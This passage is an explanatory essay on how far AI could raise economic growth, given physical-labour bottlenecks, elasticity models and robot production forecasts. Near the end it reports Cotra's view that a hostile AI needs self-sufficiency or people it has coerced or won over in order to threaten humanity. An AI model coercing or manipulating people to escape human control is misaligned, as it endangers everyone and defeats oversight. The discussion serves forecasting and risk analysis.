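The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he calculates that replacing all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. This matches the result above for an elasticity of 0.2.

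In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) prefer a value of 0.3. They start from studies of how easily machines replace labor, which typically find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the value for individual tasks must be lower. They also point out that computing power has become vastly cheaper, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

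Their formula for the gain from an unlimited supply of work that now makes up a share s of the economy is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If cognitive work is a third of GDP, an elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work of 0.3 gives a gain of about 19 percent (the paper reports 18), while an elasticity of 0.75 gives 238 percent. The gain depends far more on the elasticity than on the exact share of work that is cognitive.

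The computer figures are relevant because they show what happened when information processing became cheap and abundant, but older computers could do only what people had programmed them to do. AI that could do any remote job would replace many more kinds of work. An elasticity below 1 still seems more likely for the first years after such AI arrives, because existing homes, hospitals and factories would still need the same physical work. Over decades, people can change what they buy and how they produce it, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

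### Models of explosive growth

These calculations leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research and gradually automates the weak links. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process. In their model, automation produces more ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks.

If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their existing trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, annual growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, which is a sign that the model has reached its limits rather than a forecast.

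That explosion requires machines to eventually do every task. If people always have to do a few percent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. With the elasticity they use, unlimited automation of 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by only 3.6 if the other 5 percent stayed unchanged.

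The model relies on weak historical data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate when each industry had automated its tasks, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast scenario also requires trucks, cranes and robot arms to improve like computers, which is doubtful because heavy machines can't shrink as chips did.

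According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the elasticity stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links. This is true, but many of those links are physical, so the objection depends on a forecast that capable robots will come soon. Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if some physical bottlenecks remained impossible to automate, workers would keep a positive share of income however good AI became.

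Physical work's share of output could become very large. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, half of output goes to physical work at first. With unlimited cognitive work, output doubles and nearly all of it goes to physical work, so pay for physical work rises about fourfold. Companies would then have a much stronger reason to buy robots.

### Inventing machines that do the physical work

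AI that automated only cognitive work could still do research and engineering, and so might remove the bottleneck of physical labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, argues in detail that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the essay estimates that the combined research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year, so AI's contribution would far exceed that of human researchers soon after matching it. The essay predicts the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, slower progress where experiments take a long time, and rapid industrial expansion afterwards.

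The essay imagines the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, which would have left only about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. AI might well speed up the physics that much. But the Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, many of them to build and run its plants, and better theories alone would not have made construction ten times as fast. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) similarly suggests that manufacturing could remain a bottleneck for robots even if their abilities improved as quickly as those of AI models.

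Invention is therefore a good reason to expect that output would not stay at its ceiling for long, especially with physical work paying four times as much. But it mostly supports the view that robots would follow sooner, and doesn't show that the economy could be transformed without them.

### Reorganizing the work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task. Coey suggests in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that people and machines may do many bottleneck tasks together, so better AI also makes the people more productive. For example, if AI locates a fault before an electrician leaves the depot, the electrician can visit more houses in a day. The division of labor may also change as AI improves. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed one of Epoch AI's growth models, notes that AI systems might start as assistants to experienced workers and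 later manage or replace them.

Some physical tasks could disappear altogether. Video streaming, for example, removed most of the work of pressing, trucking and shelving discs. But digital products can't replace a meal, a roof or help with bathing a frail parent.

Reorganization should raise the ceiling without removing it. If AI guidance made every physical worker 1.4 times as productive, about the gain beginners showed in trials, the ceiling in the example with an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 2.8. Also moving half of the office workers into physical jobs would raise it to 4.2.

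### Changes that GDP would miss

AI could also transform the world without raising output much. Conversable Economist suggests that medical research may matter more for human welfare than growth does, and imagines AI giving the average person several more decades of healthy life. That would surely rank with the industrial revolution, and it might need few robots, because people already run drug factories and clinics and gave billions of doses of Covid-19 vaccines in 2021. The main physical delay would probably be in trials, since it takes a long time to confirm that a treatment adds decades to a life.

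Politics could change with even less physical work. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees, while a government with capable AI could read every citizen's messages with a small staff. War is a mixed case. Cyberattacks need no robots, and attack drones depend on navigation, which is much more advanced than the manipulation of objects, but building the drones takes physical work.

Jones adds that weak links may speed up the harm from AI while they delay the benefits. An economy gains little from strengthening one link in a chain, but breaking one can do great damage. For example, AI that is superhuman only at software could help an attacker disrupt the financial system.

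Given these possibilities, AI could plausibly meet Karnofsky's definition well before it brought explosive growth. But they are harder to forecast than economic output, and a dangerous or even world-changing technology may not change daily life as thoroughly as industrialization did.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

The need for robots is clearest for self-sufficient AI, and forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ by decades. In their 2026 conversation, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI could keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra considers the milestone important partly because an AI that wanted to wipe out humanity would first need to be able to operate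 without humans.

They disagree about whether control or bodies limit today's robots more, but settling that would leave several other disputes, including how many robots AI would need. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Cotra talks of millions. If humanoid output grows by 50 to 100 percent a year, total output will reach ten million sometime between 2033 and 2036, and 100 million between 2036 and 2042. Production alone therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's date if ten million robots are enough, but it very nearly does if AI needs a billion.

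Another dispute is about how many people an economy run by AI would still need for physical work. Lee expects specialized machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because they would have to be in many places, such as a mine in Chile or a crawl space where a fibre cable needs connecting. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough, because general-purpose robots could do the leftover tasks. She compares this with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, after decades in which each program did one thing.

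Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. If it needed only a few thousand, a hostile AI could rely on people it had coerced or won over, so it would be dangerous even without being self-sufficient.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that chips are scarce enough for companies to profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Apple's robot tests support her somewhat, because practice helped a general model a great deal in simulation, but a failed attempt in a real chip factory can ruin expensive equipment.

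Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ partly because they disagree about technologies other than humanoids. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology. Lee accepts that very capable AI would probably find some such route but thinks it could take decades, and neither has much evidence for their view.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how good they are. Cotra would also follow robot hands and benchmarks, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people it still needs. Lee puts more weight on cost and ease of repair. He would see a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor. If robotics advanced but few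 humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would also count specialized machines as progress.

By late 2026, several of these signs had come to favor Cotra's view. Humanoid shipments were growing fast, prices were falling, and general models had become much better at controlling robot arms. But few of the humanoids were doing ordinary work, so the rise in shipments is weaker evidence against Lee than it looks. He meant robots that employers could substitute for more and more of their workers.
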